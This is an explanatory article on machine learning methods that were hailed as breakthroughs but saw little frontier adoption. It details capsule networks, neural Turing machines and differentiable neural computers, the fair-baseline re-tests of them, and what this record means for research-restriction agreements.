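# Machine learning advances that were hailed as breakthroughs but added little to frontier capability

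## What counts as a hailed advance and what counts as a failure

Machine learning researchers often announce new methods as major advances, but many of these methods add little to the most capable AI systems. Capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognising images, are a well-known example. This record raises the question of whether anyone can decide in advance which research to restrict. Draft agreements to halt AI development, such as the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would require such decisions because they would ban research that advances toward AI far smarter than humans.

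A body that makes these decisions can mistakenly restrict an idea that would have come to nothing (a false positive) or let through one that looks minor but later turns out to matter (a false negative). How often either error happens depends on how one defines a promising idea and a failure. A hailed advance is a method that its authors, the press or prize committees presented at the time as a major step forward. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date.

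### Neural networks and how researchers compare them

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The layers contain numbers called parameters. During training, the network processes examples, and a procedure called an optimizer slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The network's architecture specifies which operations it applies, in what order, and how they connect.

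A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors across an image, so it can detect an edge or a texture anywhere in it. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the classic version.

Today's language models use the transformer, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its central operation is attention, through which each position in a text draws on others. For every position the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Take the word "it" in "she folded the map because it was torn". The network multiplies the query for "it" with the key of each word, entry by entry, and adds up the products; a large total means a close match. A function called softmax turns these totals into positive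 weights that sum to one. The output for "it" is the average of all the values under those weights. If three words had totals of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In symbols:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values for all positions, and the product QKᵀ holds the match between every query and every key. Each match is a sum of d products, where d is the length of each query and key. If the entries of the queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, this sum has variance d. Dividing by √d keeps the sums from becoming so large that training gets almost no signal through softmax.

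Attention needs n² comparisons for a text of n positions, so doubling the text's length quadruples this part of the work. This has motivated many attempts to design forms of attention that need less computation. But attention also lets a computer process all positions at once during training, whereas a recurrent network must process them in order. On English-to-German translation, the larger model of Vaswani and colleagues scored 28.4 on a standard measure of translation quality. The best earlier system, a combination of several convolutional networks, had scored 26.36 and needed more than three times the training compute.

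Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The 2017 translation model took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, which is roughly 170,000 times as much. Hardly anyone can afford to try a new idea at that scale first, so nearly all early evidence about a method comes from much smaller models.

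In such a trial, researchers compare the new method with a baseline, the existing method it would replace. They may also run an ablation, in which they remove or revert one component of a working system to measure what it contributed. Two common measures are validation loss and downstream evaluation. Validation loss is a model's average prediction error on text held out from training. For a language model, the error on each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, so a lower loss is better. Downstream evaluation means scoring the model on tasks such as question answering.

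These measures usually agree, but they can differ sharply. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) replaced the softmax in attention with the simpler sigmoid function in a model of 1.2 billion parameters. Validation loss ended only 2.4% worse than the baseline, but average accuracy on twelve downstream tasks fell from 48% to 32%. This mismatch occurred mainly with changes to the output of attention. For other harmful changes, the loss and the task scores broadly agreed.

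A gain can also come from chance, because training starts from random parameter values and takes the data in random order, both fixed by a number called the random seed. When Zhao and colleagues trained their unchanged baseline with three seeds, its average accuracy was 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%. From this spread, called the noise floor, they concluded that a claimed gain of less than about half a percentage point could be luck.

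### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements in loss and accuracy are hard to compare because the two have different units. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed measuring improvements in training compute instead. Two models are trained with the same compute C, one with the new method and one without it. C′ is the estimated compute that the old method would need to match the better result, and the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A method that reaches the same loss with half the compute has a gain of 2.

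A gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a method as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to help in every domain and many methods help in only one. The gain can also differ between small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat it as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. In their experiments, the gain from replacing an LSTM with a transformer was scale-dependent, at about 8 for an easy loss target and 29 for a harder one. Most of the smaller changes they tested had gains below 2 that stayed roughly constant as the models grew. Gains also overlap. When they combined the improvements they had measured one by one, the total gain was little more than a third of the product of the separate gains.

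### What marks an idea as hailed

The signs that an advance was hailed all date from the time of its publication: its authors' claims, press coverage, prizes, and a surge of follow-up papers. Capsule networks had several of these signs. Air Street Press, an AI investment firm's publication, recalls that people called them "potentially revolutionary" and an "amazing breakthrough", and that a run of research followed.

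Authors' claims are the weakest of these signs, since almost every paper that proposes a method reports that it works. Strong wording is also easy to write. DeepSeek (2026), in its technical report on the V4 models, called its handling of very long texts a "dramatic leap" and a "breakthrough", which may be fair, but it could have used the same words if they were not. A surge of follow-up papers shows that other researchers cared, though their reasons can have little to do with merit. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, described waves of biomedical research that formed because a new technology had become available, and listed grants, prestigious journals and novelty-seeking among the motives.

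A muted reception proves little either. Air Street Press reviewed the first discussion of *Attention Is All You Need* on the forum Hacker News. Many commenters were interested or admiring, but some expected the paper to be out of date within months, and one asked what it could do for capsule networks.

Hailed advances are thus a small part of the published research that claims an improvement. The failure rate for ordinary published tweaks may be higher or lower than the rate for the few ideas that people thought revolutionary.

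### Four ways to fail

A new method can fall short in four ways. It may not beat an equally tuned baseline, its gain may disappear in larger models, the developers of leading models may not use it, or its gain may be real but too small to matter.

Tuning means searching for good training settings, such as how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the ones they compare it with. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers after tuning each one fairly, and most of the advertised speedups over AdamW, the standard choice, disappeared. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, instead kept the settings fixed for nearly all of the variants they tried. This takes less compute, but it may favour the baseline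 if the settings were developed for it. Methods also have to be compared at equal compute. In the same study, a change called mixture of softmaxes improved the model but made it almost 40% slower.

A method can pass this test and still fail in a larger model. HybridNorm changes where a transformer rescales the numbers that flow through it. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, it beat the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters by a statistically significant margin, even after correction for the number of methods tested. At 3 billion parameters, its training collapsed with all three seeds they tried, though they acknowledge that different settings might have prevented this. A gain that depends on scale can also look modest in a small trial. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods harm small models but would help large ones. Researchers would normally discard such methods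 before testing them at larger scale.

The plain form of hyper-connections failed in a controlled trial, but a leading developer adopted a modified form, so the line of work as a whole did not fail. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a single stream of numbers that runs through the network. Hyper-connections widen this to several parallel streams and learn how to mix them. Zhao and colleagues found in May 2026 that their version scored two percentage points below the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters and broke down at 3 billion. The same year, DeepSeek used a modified form in V4, whose larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters. Its engineers had also found the plain form unstable, so they required the mixing weights to be non-negative and sum to one along every row and column, which prevents mixing from amplifying the signal as it passes from layer to layer. The two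 results are even harder to compare because Zhao and colleagues had tested a simplified version of the original method.

Adoption is also an imperfect test because outsiders can check it only for models whose developers publish the design. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in two such models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, but could not cover closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers may also favour their own inventions, or at least cite them more. DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 innovations Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3.

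There is no agreed threshold for a gain that matters, but gains can be compared with the growth of training budgets. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate of about 4.1 times per year for notable models. At that pace, a gain of 2 equals about six months of growth. The best optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* had a speedup of 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, which equals less than a month. Developers may still want an optimizer with a small speedup for other reasons. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a newer alternative to AdamW, and cited stability as well as speed. Compute-equivalent gain also misses some valuable work. FlashAttention, a faster way of running attention on existing chips, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations counted.

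### Why famous failures cannot give a failure rate

Air Street Press lists capsule networks with other ideas that disappointed, including neural architecture search, federated learning (training on data that stays on separate devices) and chips modelled on the brain. Such a list is useful for seeing what went wrong, but it cannot show how often hailed ideas disappoint, because it includes only those that did. Ten failures might come from a pool of twelve hailed ideas or a thousand. Barnett's catalogue has the opposite bias, since all 36 of its innovations were used in a leading model and it therefore contains no failures.

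Measuring a base rate, the share of a group of ideas that succeed, requires defining the group without looking at the outcomes. In an example from medicine, Ioannidis describes a follow-up of 101 articles published from 1979 to 1983 in six top basic-science journals that clearly promised a major clinical application. By 2003, 27 of the technologies had reached a published randomized trial, and 19 had at least one positive result. Five were in licensed clinical use when Ioannidis wrote, and one was in wide use. The failure rate for this group is 73% if success means reaching a published randomized trial, and 99% if it means wide use.

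*Clinical impact of high-profile animal-based research reported in the UK national press* (Bailey and Balls, 2020) selects its cases by press coverage, which comes closer to the idea of a hailed advance. Bailey and Balls searched British national newspapers from 1995 for animal research that involved a specific treatment and promised clinical benefit, and found 27 "breakthroughs". Twenty-five years later, they judged one a success, three partial successes, 20 failures and three inconclusive. Bailey works for Cruelty Free International, which campaigns against animal testing, and the grading was strict, with unapproved treatments generally counted as failures. Even so, anyone can repeat the exercise, because the list comes from newspapers published long before the outcomes were known.

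The design of these medical studies can be used for machine learning, but their percentages do not apply, because a developer can adopt a method without clinical trials or a regulator's consent. The studies also waited two decades or more, while many of the disputed machine learning methods are only a few years old, so any verdict on them should state the date it was made.

In machine learning, the closest thing to a group fixed in advance is the re-test, a study that runs many published methods again under the same conditions. Re-tests give actual failure rates, but only for the methods the researchers chose and at the sizes they had the resources to test. Zhao and colleagues state that their 20 configurations are neither a complete list nor a random sample. Case histories give no failure rate, but they can reveal why an idea stalled and whether anyone could have foreseen it. Inventories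 of leading models show which methods survived, and ablations estimate how much those methods contributed. Prediction studies, in which people or AI models judge ideas before seeing the results, give the most direct evidence on restriction because a regulator would have to do the same.

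## Capsule networks

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at Google and the University of Toronto, did much to make convolutional networks the standard way of recognising images. *A new way for machines to see, in Toronto* (Metz, New York Times, November 2017) recounts that in 2012 he and two graduate students built a network that identified common objects more accurately than had seemed possible. By 2017 Hinton was working on a replacement, the capsule network. "History is going to repeat itself," he told the newspaper, and then added, "I think." The University of Toronto's *With latest AI research, U of T's Geoffrey Hinton aims to improve* (2017) relayed the remark and suggested that the new work might be just as important as the old.

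Others were enthusiastic too. The Morning Paper blog post *Dynamic routing between capsules* (2017) noted "big excitement" about capsules, which the blog covered in the same week as a program that had taught itself to play Go. Futurism titled its article *We've Finally Created an AI Network That's Been Decades in the Making*. Ontario's research minister quoted the New York Times article in the provincial legislature and called Hinton a champion.

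Hinton was more careful in front of a technical audience, telling a Toronto conference that capsules worked impressively on small datasets but "until it works on large datasets, you shouldn't believe it". The University of Toronto's *How U of T's 'godfather' of deep learning is reimagining AI*, which reported the talk, also quoted the psychologist Gary Marcus, who thought it was too early to tell how far the design would go.

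### The problem of viewpoint

A convolutional network handles sideways shifts in an object's position well because it applies the same detectors everywhere in the image. It has no built-in way to handle rotation, stretching or changes in size. In Metz's example, a network trained only on side views of a coffee cup is unlikely to recognise one turned upside down.

To help a network recognise objects from different views, developers can add detectors for every combination of angle, size and slant, or they can collect more labelled images. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) argued in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* that the number of detectors or images needed grows exponentially with the number of ways the view can vary. If each kind of change needs ten versions of a detector, three kinds need 1,000. Sabour and colleagues also objected to max-pooling, a common step that keeps only the strongest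 response in each small region and discards its exact position.

Capsule networks were meant to recognise whole objects from the arrangement of their parts. Hinton explained the idea using a face in an interview with Synced, *Geoffrey Hinton Discusses His Latest Research and the Future of AI* (2021). A possible eye and a possible nose each imply a position for the face. If the two positions coincide, the image probably contains a face. The position of a nose relative to its face stays the same when the whole face tilts or shrinks, so a network that has learned this relation should be able to use it from any viewpoint.

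### Routing by agreement

An ordinary artificial neuron outputs a single number. A capsule is a group of neurons whose outputs form a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. The arrow's length represents the probability that a particular object or part, such as the loop of a 6, is present in the image, and the arrow's direction represents properties of that object or part, such as its position, size and slant.

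A probability cannot exceed 1, so the network passes each capsule's total input s through a squashing function to get the output v:

v = (‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²)) · (s / ‖s‖)

Here ‖s‖ is the length of s. The right-hand factor keeps the direction of s and sets the length to 1, and the left-hand factor then reduces that length to between 0 and 1. Inputs of length 0.1, 1 and 10 give outputs of length 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99.

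Capsules for parts sit in a lower layer and capsules for wholes, their possible parents, in the layer above. For every part i and every possible parent j, the network computes a prediction vector:

û(j|i) = W(ij) u(i)

The vector u(i) is the part's output, and W(ij) is a table of weights that the network learns during training. The result is an estimate of the parent's properties based on this part alone. A slanted stroke, for instance, might imply a 4 with the same slant. The parent's total input is a weighted sum of all the predictions it receives:

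s(j) = Σᵢ c(ij) û(j|i)

The weights c(ij) are called coupling coefficients. For each part they sum to 1 across all its possible parents, so they describe how the part divides its output. The network does not learn them in training but works them out afresh for each image, in a loop called routing by agreement:

1. Set a score b(ij) to zero for every pair of part and parent.
2. Apply softmax to each part's scores to get its coupling coefficients.
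3. Compute each parent's total input and squash it to get the parent's output v(j).
4. Multiply v(j) with the prediction û(j|i) entry by entry, add up the products, and add this total, the agreement, to the score b(ij).
5. Return to step 2.

For example, a part might have two possible parents, A and B. Both scores start at zero, so the couplings start at 0.5 each. If the part's agreement stays fixed at 0.8 with A and 0.1 with B, the scores after one update are 0.8 and 0.1, and softmax gives couplings of about 0.67 and 0.33. After a second update, the scores are 1.6 and 0.2, and the couplings are about 0.80 and 0.20. Sabour and colleagues recommended three rounds, so the parents' final outputs would use this last split. In a real network, the agreements also change between rounds because each parent's output shifts toward the predictions with the largest weights.

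The loop resembles attention, which also applies softmax to sums of products. But in attention, each receiving position spreads a total weight of 1 over its sources, so it always gets some input. In routing, each part instead spreads that total over its parents, so a parent can get almost no input.

### The 2017 results

Sabour and colleagues tested the idea with a small network called CapsNet. Two convolutional layers feed 1,152 part capsules of 8 numbers each, and these feed ten digit capsules of 16 numbers each, one for each digit. Routing happens only between these two groups. Training penalises the network when the correct digit's vector is shorter than 0.9 or another digit's vector is longer than 0.1. It also trains a second, smaller network to redraw the image from the correct digit's vector, so that the 16 numbers capture what the digit looks like. Altering one of these numbers at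 a time changed the redrawn digit's stroke thickness, width or skew.

CapsNet beat convolutional baselines in three comparisons. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, its error rate was 0.25%, compared with 0.39% for the baseline, a difference of 14 images out of 10,000. On pairs of heavily overlapping digits, the rates were 5.2% and 8.1%. The third comparison used affNIST, whose digits are slightly rotated, stretched or resized. Neither network had trained on such changes. Both were about 99.2% accurate on ordinary digits, but on affNIST CapsNet scored 79% and the baseline 66%.

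An ablation in "Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" gave an early hint that routing mattered less than the title suggested. With a single round of routing, the couplings between capsules never move from their equal starting values. This version still had an error rate of 0.29% on MNIST, so most of the advantage over the baseline did not depend on repeated routing. Repeated routing helped more on overlapping digits, where the single-round version had an error rate of 7.5% and the extra rounds accounted for most of the improvement over the baseline, to 5.2%.

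CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, was a harder test. Seven capsule networks combined had an error rate of 10.6%, which Sabour and colleagues said was about the same as that of the first convolutional networks applied to the dataset. They suggested that capsules tend to model everything in an image, and that the backgrounds in these photographs varied too much for a network of reasonable size to capture.

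The paper's conclusion was also more modest than the headlines. It likened capsules to recurrent networks for speech recognition at the start of the century, and predicted that capsules would need many more small insights to beat a highly developed technology. Anyone judging in 2017 whether capsules would advance AI had to weigh the inventor's record and three good results on digits against one mediocre result on photographs.

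### Does routing help?

Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, compared five published routing methods with two trivial substitutes, changing nothing else in the networks. One substitute used equal couplings that never change, and the other used random couplings. On CIFAR-10, the original method scored 88.4% with three rounds of routing, against 90.9% with equal couplings and 91.1% with random ones. More rounds lowered its accuracy, to 86.5% after ten. Only one of the five methods beat both substitutes, by 0.15 percentage points, well within the variation between the three runs.

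Routing did not help with changes of viewpoint either. Paik and colleagues trained networks on digits rotated by up to 30 degrees and tested them on digits rotated by up to 180. The original routing method scored 59.1%, while equal couplings scored 61.7%. In another experiment, they trained networks with routing and switched to equal or random couplings only for the test. Accuracy usually stayed about the same or improved slightly. They explain this by arguing that a capsule network's answer depends mainly on the initial predictions, and that the routing loop rarely changes the answer but makes the couplings more extreme.

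These experiments leave open whether capsule networks as a whole beat convolutional ones. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) tested this in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* and found the 2017 convolutional baseline weak. It lacked global average pooling, a common step that makes the result less sensitive to position by averaging each detector's response over the whole image. Its detectors were also only 5 pixels wide, while CapsNet's were 9. With 5-pixel detectors, CapsNet's affNIST accuracy fell from 79% to 70%.

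They then built a convolutional network with the same two convolutional layers as CapsNet, followed by average pooling and an output layer. It scored 94.1% on affNIST with 5.3 million parameters, while CapsNet scored 79% with 13.5 million. Later capsule designs had already reached about 93%, but the best of those in the comparison no longer used dynamic routing.

Average pooling works poorly on overlapping digits because it blends them together, and CapsNet clearly beat the pooled network on that task. Gu and colleagues therefore used a different convolutional network, with wide detectors and no pooling, which scored 97.1% against CapsNet's 95.2%. No single convolutional network in their study won every comparison. In an ablation on the same task with a smaller training set, replacing routing with equal couplings cut CapsNet's accuracy from 93.3% to 90.1%. Gu and colleagues attributed routing's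 benefit to the extra modelling capacity that it and the separate weight tables provide. They also found the squashing function and the redrawing of images useful, but both work in convolutional networks too.

### Why deeper capsule networks lose their capsules

CapsNet had one routing step, but the original idea was a hierarchy in which edges form strokes, strokes form shapes and shapes form objects. For *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues trained 121 architectures of different depths and widths to see whether such a hierarchy emerges, and found no sign of one.

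One of the designs Mitterreiter and colleagues tested had four layers of 16 capsules and an output layer of ten. If routing worked as intended, a capsule would send its output to different capsules in the next layer depending on the image. The researchers measured how much the couplings varied between images and converted this into an effective number of destinations per capsule. It was about 1.7 in the second layer and 1.8 in the third, so the route was nearly the same for every image. Many capsules also stopped responding to any image. Averaged over ten training runs, the number of live capsules was 16 in the first layer and 14.9, 7.0 and 5.9 in the next three. On average, the third and fourth layers therefore had too few live capsules to reserve one for each of the ten digits.

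Mitterreiter and colleagues traced the dead capsules to vanishing gradients. A gradient measures how the error would change if a value in the network changed slightly, and the optimizer uses it to decide how far to move each parameter. The gradient for a capsule's weight tables is proportional to the capsule's output, and the gradient for the output is proportional to the entries in those tables. If the output and the entries are both close to zero, so are both gradients, and the capsule stays dead. Output capsules avoid this because the training error acts on them directly. Mitterreiter and colleagues say attention avoids it because it applies softmax in the other direction.

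Capsules also struggled with larger images. On ImageNet, a benchmark of more than a million photographs, the best capsule variant that Mitterreiter and colleagues could find, a 2019 design with a different routing method, reached 60.07% accuracy. The leading transformer and convolutional systems reached 90.88% and 90.02%. Nobody had shown that the original CapsNet worked on ImageNet at all, so capsules had not met the condition Hinton set in 2017. Mitterreiter and colleagues concluded that CapsNet most likely cannot scale beyond toy examples, but they focused on the original routing method and noted that capsules have no formal definition against which to judge every later variant.

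### The hardware explanation

Capsules may also have struggled because existing chips and software were poorly suited to them. Barham and Isard argued in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) that numerical computing software had become very good at a few standard operations and correspondingly bad at anything new. They had run into this problem in their own capsule research, according to The Morning Paper's summary, *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (2019).

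Nearly all machine learning research uses accelerators, chips such as GPUs that do many simple calculations at once. Engineers write and tune the code for common operations by hand. Capsule operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but accelerators had no hand-tuned code for them. Barham and Isard tried tools that generate code automatically. On a standard convolution, an hour-long search produced code eight times slower than the best available. The most practical solution was to build capsule operations from standard ones, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

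*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) used capsules as an example of a wider pattern in which ideas win because they suit the available hardware and software. A new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so manufacturers design for work that already has customers. Unsuitable hardware and software once held back neural networks too, and anyone who judged them by their results in the 1990s would have wrongly dismissed them. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow at multiplying large tables of numbers, and the popular programming languages were better suited to logical rules. Neural networks gained broad acceptance only after researchers began training them on GPUs, which were developed for graphics. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later,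 another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Slow code could explain why few people trained large capsule networks, but not the results on small ones. Paik and colleagues compared routing against equal couplings inside the same networks, and slow code does not make a network less accurate after the same amount of training. Gu and colleagues used images of 40 by 40 pixels or smaller, which CapsNet could train on without difficulty. The vanishing gradients follow from the equations and would occur on any chip.

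Part of the computational load is also inherent in the method. According to Mitterreiter and colleagues, the number of operations for n capsules with vectors of length d is proportional to n²d² for routing and to n²d + nd² for attention. With 1,000 vectors of length 64, routing would need about 60 times as many operations as attention, ignoring constant factors.

The hardware explanation is more persuasive for the general idea of capsules than for CapsNet. Sabour and colleagues expected progress to require many small insights, and researchers find fewer of them when every experiment is slow. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

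### What became of capsules

Hinton himself soon abandoned the 2017 design. At a conference in February 2020, he joked that the earlier versions "were all wrong, but this one's right", according to AIhub's *aaai20 turing award session* (2020). The new version, described in *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (Kosiorek, Teh and Hinton, 2019), learned from images without labels by finding wholes from which it could reconstruct the parts.

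In Craig Smith's interview for the podcast Eye on AI, which Synced published, Hinton said that his group had expected capsules to be easy to get working with labelled images. He also described a weakness of routing. A circle in a drawing could be a left eye, a right eye or the wheel of a car, so it produces predictions for many possible wholes, nearly all of them wrong. Dynamic routing was supposed to sort these out but was complicated to make work. The new version replaced this routing, the most distinctive part of capsules, with a form of transformer, the mechanism that was already taking over language processing. The transformer compared the parts with one another before the network predicted the whole. If a triangle sits where a nose should be, for example, the circle is probably an eye.

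His next proposal, GLOM, kept the goal of representing parts and wholes but dropped routing. In a lecture for the US National Science Foundation, he introduced it as an imaginary system, and Mitterreiter and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet implemented it. In May 2025, Noor asked in *Are Capsule Networks Still Relevant or Headed for the Trash?* whether capsules would join the ideas that never caught on.

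On the evidence up to that date, CapsNet failed three of the four tests. Better-designed convolutional networks outperformed it on its own benchmarks, its advantage did not extend to large collections of photographs, and developers of leading models did not adopt it. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose published designs Barnett catalogued, are transformers without capsules. The remaining test, whether a real gain is large enough to matter, hardly applies, because little of the original gain remained after a fair comparison.

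## Neural Turing machines and their successors

Capsule networks lost most of their advantage once researchers compared them with better baselines. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had introduced the neural Turing machine three years before CapsNet. Other researchers reproduced its main results, but those results came from toy tasks, and the method never spread to leading models.

*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) introduced a network designed to learn simple algorithms, such as copying or sorting a list, from examples of inputs and outputs. In principle, a recurrent network can carry out any procedure that a computer can, but training one to do so is hard. An LSTM has to hold everything it remembers in its internal state, and its parameter count grows with the square of that state's size. Graves and colleagues gave their network a separate memory, a table that can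 gain rows without adding parameters. A neural network called the controller reads and writes this table through components called heads. The design is named after the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

An ordinary computer fetches one memory cell at a time. A network cannot easily learn to do this by gradient descent, because a small change in its parameters either leaves the choice of cell unchanged or switches it abruptly. The heads of a neural Turing machine therefore access every memory row at once, giving each row a weight that changes smoothly with the parameters.

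Graves and colleagues called their experiments preliminary, but the press made bolder claims. IBTimes UK ran the headline *Google's DeepMind Builds Artificial Intelligence Computer That Mimics Human Brain*. ARN's *Google AI project apes memory programs sort like human* reported that the system could "even program like a human". New Scientist described the hope that such a machine would program itself and so need no programmers, in a passage quoted in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' blog post *Self-programming computers (little fake brains) fuel new start-up* (2014).

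### One step of memory access

At each step, a head gives every row of the memory M a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The controller first outputs a key k, and the head computes the key's cosine similarity with each row. This is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The head multiplies the similarities by a key strength β, which the controller also outputs, and applies softmax:

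w_c(i) = exp(β · cos(k, M(i))) / Σⱼ exp(β · cos(k, M(j)))

A larger β concentrates the weight on the best match. This finds a row by its content, but many algorithms also need to move to the next row whatever it contains. The head therefore adjusts the weights in three more operations:

w_g(i) = g · w_c(i) + (1 − g) · w_prev(i)

w_s(i) = Σⱼ w_g(j) · s(i − j)

w(i) = w_s(i)^γ / Σⱼ w_s(j)^γ

The first mixes the content weights with the head's weights from the previous step, in a proportion g between 0 and 1. The second shifts the weights along the table, wrapping around from the last row to the first. Here s(1) is the share of the weight that moves forward by one row, s(0) the share that stays, and so on. A shift split between several moves spreads the weight over neighbouring rows, so the third operation sharpens the weights again by raising them to a power γ of at least 1.

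Take a memory with three rows, a key of (1, 0) and β = 3. At the previous step, the head had all its weight on row 2. With g = 0.9, a shift of exactly one row and γ = 2, the weights develop as follows:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Cosine similarity with the key | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weights after softmax | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| After mixing with the previous weights | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
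| After the shift | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| After sharpening | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.04 |

The key matched row 1, and the shift moved the focus to row 2. A read head returns the weighted average of the rows, Σᵢ w(i) M(i). Here the result is about (0.10, 0.91), close to the contents of row 2.

A write head computes its weights in the same way. It then partly erases each row and adds new content, using an erase vector e and an add vector a:

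M(i) ← M(i) · (1 − w(i) e) + w(i) a

The multiplication works entry by entry. With the final weights above and e = (1, 1) and a = (0.5, 0.5), row 2 becomes about (0.44, 0.56), and no number in the other rows changes by more than about 0.04.

### Copying, repeating and sorting

In the copy task, the network received a sequence of random eight-bit vectors and had to reproduce it from memory. Graves and colleagues trained it on sequences of up to 20 vectors. It then copied sequences of 30 and 50 with very few mistakes, whereas an LSTM's performance deteriorated quickly beyond 20. At length 120, the neural Turing machine duplicated one vector, which pushed all the later ones back one place. The pattern of reads and writes showed that it stored each vector in the next row of memory, returned to the start and read the rows in order, much as a human programmer would.

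The repeat-copy task added a number specifying how many copies to make. After training on up to ten vectors and ten repeats, the network handled sequences twice as long almost perfectly. When the number of repeats doubled instead, it still copied fairly accurately but failed to track how many copies it had made, producing the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. In the sorting task, it received 20 vectors with priorities and had to return the 16 with the highest priorities in order. It clearly beat the LSTM, but Graves and colleagues reported no test on longer lists, so this result is weaker evidence that the network had learned a general algorithm.

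In *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, Collier and Beel (2018) reproduced the neural Turing machine's advantage over LSTMs. They trained their own version ten times on each of three of the original tasks. It learned copying four to five times faster than an LSTM, but repeat-copy only 1.44 times faster. The third task was to look at a list of items and then name the one that followed a given item, and the LSTM failed to learn it in the time available.

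### The differentiable neural computer

DeepMind published a successor to the neural Turing machine, the differentiable neural computer (DNC), in *Nature*. Graves, Wayne and colleagues listed three weaknesses of the earlier machine in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (2016). Blocks of stored data could overlap and corrupt each other, the network could not free memory rows it no longer needed, and it lost track of the order of its writes whenever the write head jumped elsewhere.

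The DNC kept the search by content but replaced the shifts. It tracks how heavily each row is used so that a write head can go to a free row, and the controller can release a row after reading it. A second table, L, stores the order of writing. The entry L(i, j) is close to 1 if the network wrote to row i directly after row j. Multiplying L by a head's current weights moves the focus to the rows written next, and multiplying the transpose of L by those weights moves it to the rows written just before.

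The Nature paper tested DNCs on bAbI, a set of 20 types of computer-generated question-answering puzzles. In a typical one, sheep fear wolves, Gertrude is a sheep, and the question is what Gertrude fears. The best of 20 trained DNCs got 3.8% of the questions wrong and failed two of the 20 types, meaning its error rate on them was above 5%. The best earlier system trained on all types together had an error rate of 7.5% and failed six.

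Graves and colleagues also trained DNCs on random graphs, then tested them on a map of part of the London Underground. When told which lines to follow for seven steps, the DNC named the correct route 98.8% of the time. It found a shortest path of four steps in 55.3% of cases, even though the researchers restricted its output to connections that existed on the map. It correctly answered 81.8% of questions about relatives in an invented family tree.

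Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher who had reviewed the paper for Nature, called the progress "remarkable" in Scientific American's *Google's AI Reasons Its Way around the London Underground* and considered this kind of extension very important for reaching human-level AI. The same article pointed out that solving the puzzles would not be impressive for a program written to do so. DeepMind's *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) described the DNC as a step toward networks that deliberate and reason. The computer scientist Herbert Jaeger was less enthusiastic, calling the DNC "just one among dozens" of clever new learning systems in IEEE Spectrum's *Google's Deep Mind Boosts Memory to Navigate London Underground*.

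### Why it did not spread

Training was unreliable. DeepMind released no code for the neural Turing machine, and Collier and Beel found seven open-source versions. Three of these came with warnings that training sometimes crashed because the gradients stopped being valid numbers. The original description did not specify what the memory contains before the first step, and Collier and Beel found that this choice strongly affected the speed of learning. Five of the seven versions filled the memory with random numbers. In Collier and Beel's tests, networks that started this way failed to solve the copy task in the allotted time, while networks that started with a tiny constant learned fastest on all three tasks they tested. Their finished version, which differed from the others in other details too, trained without crashing.

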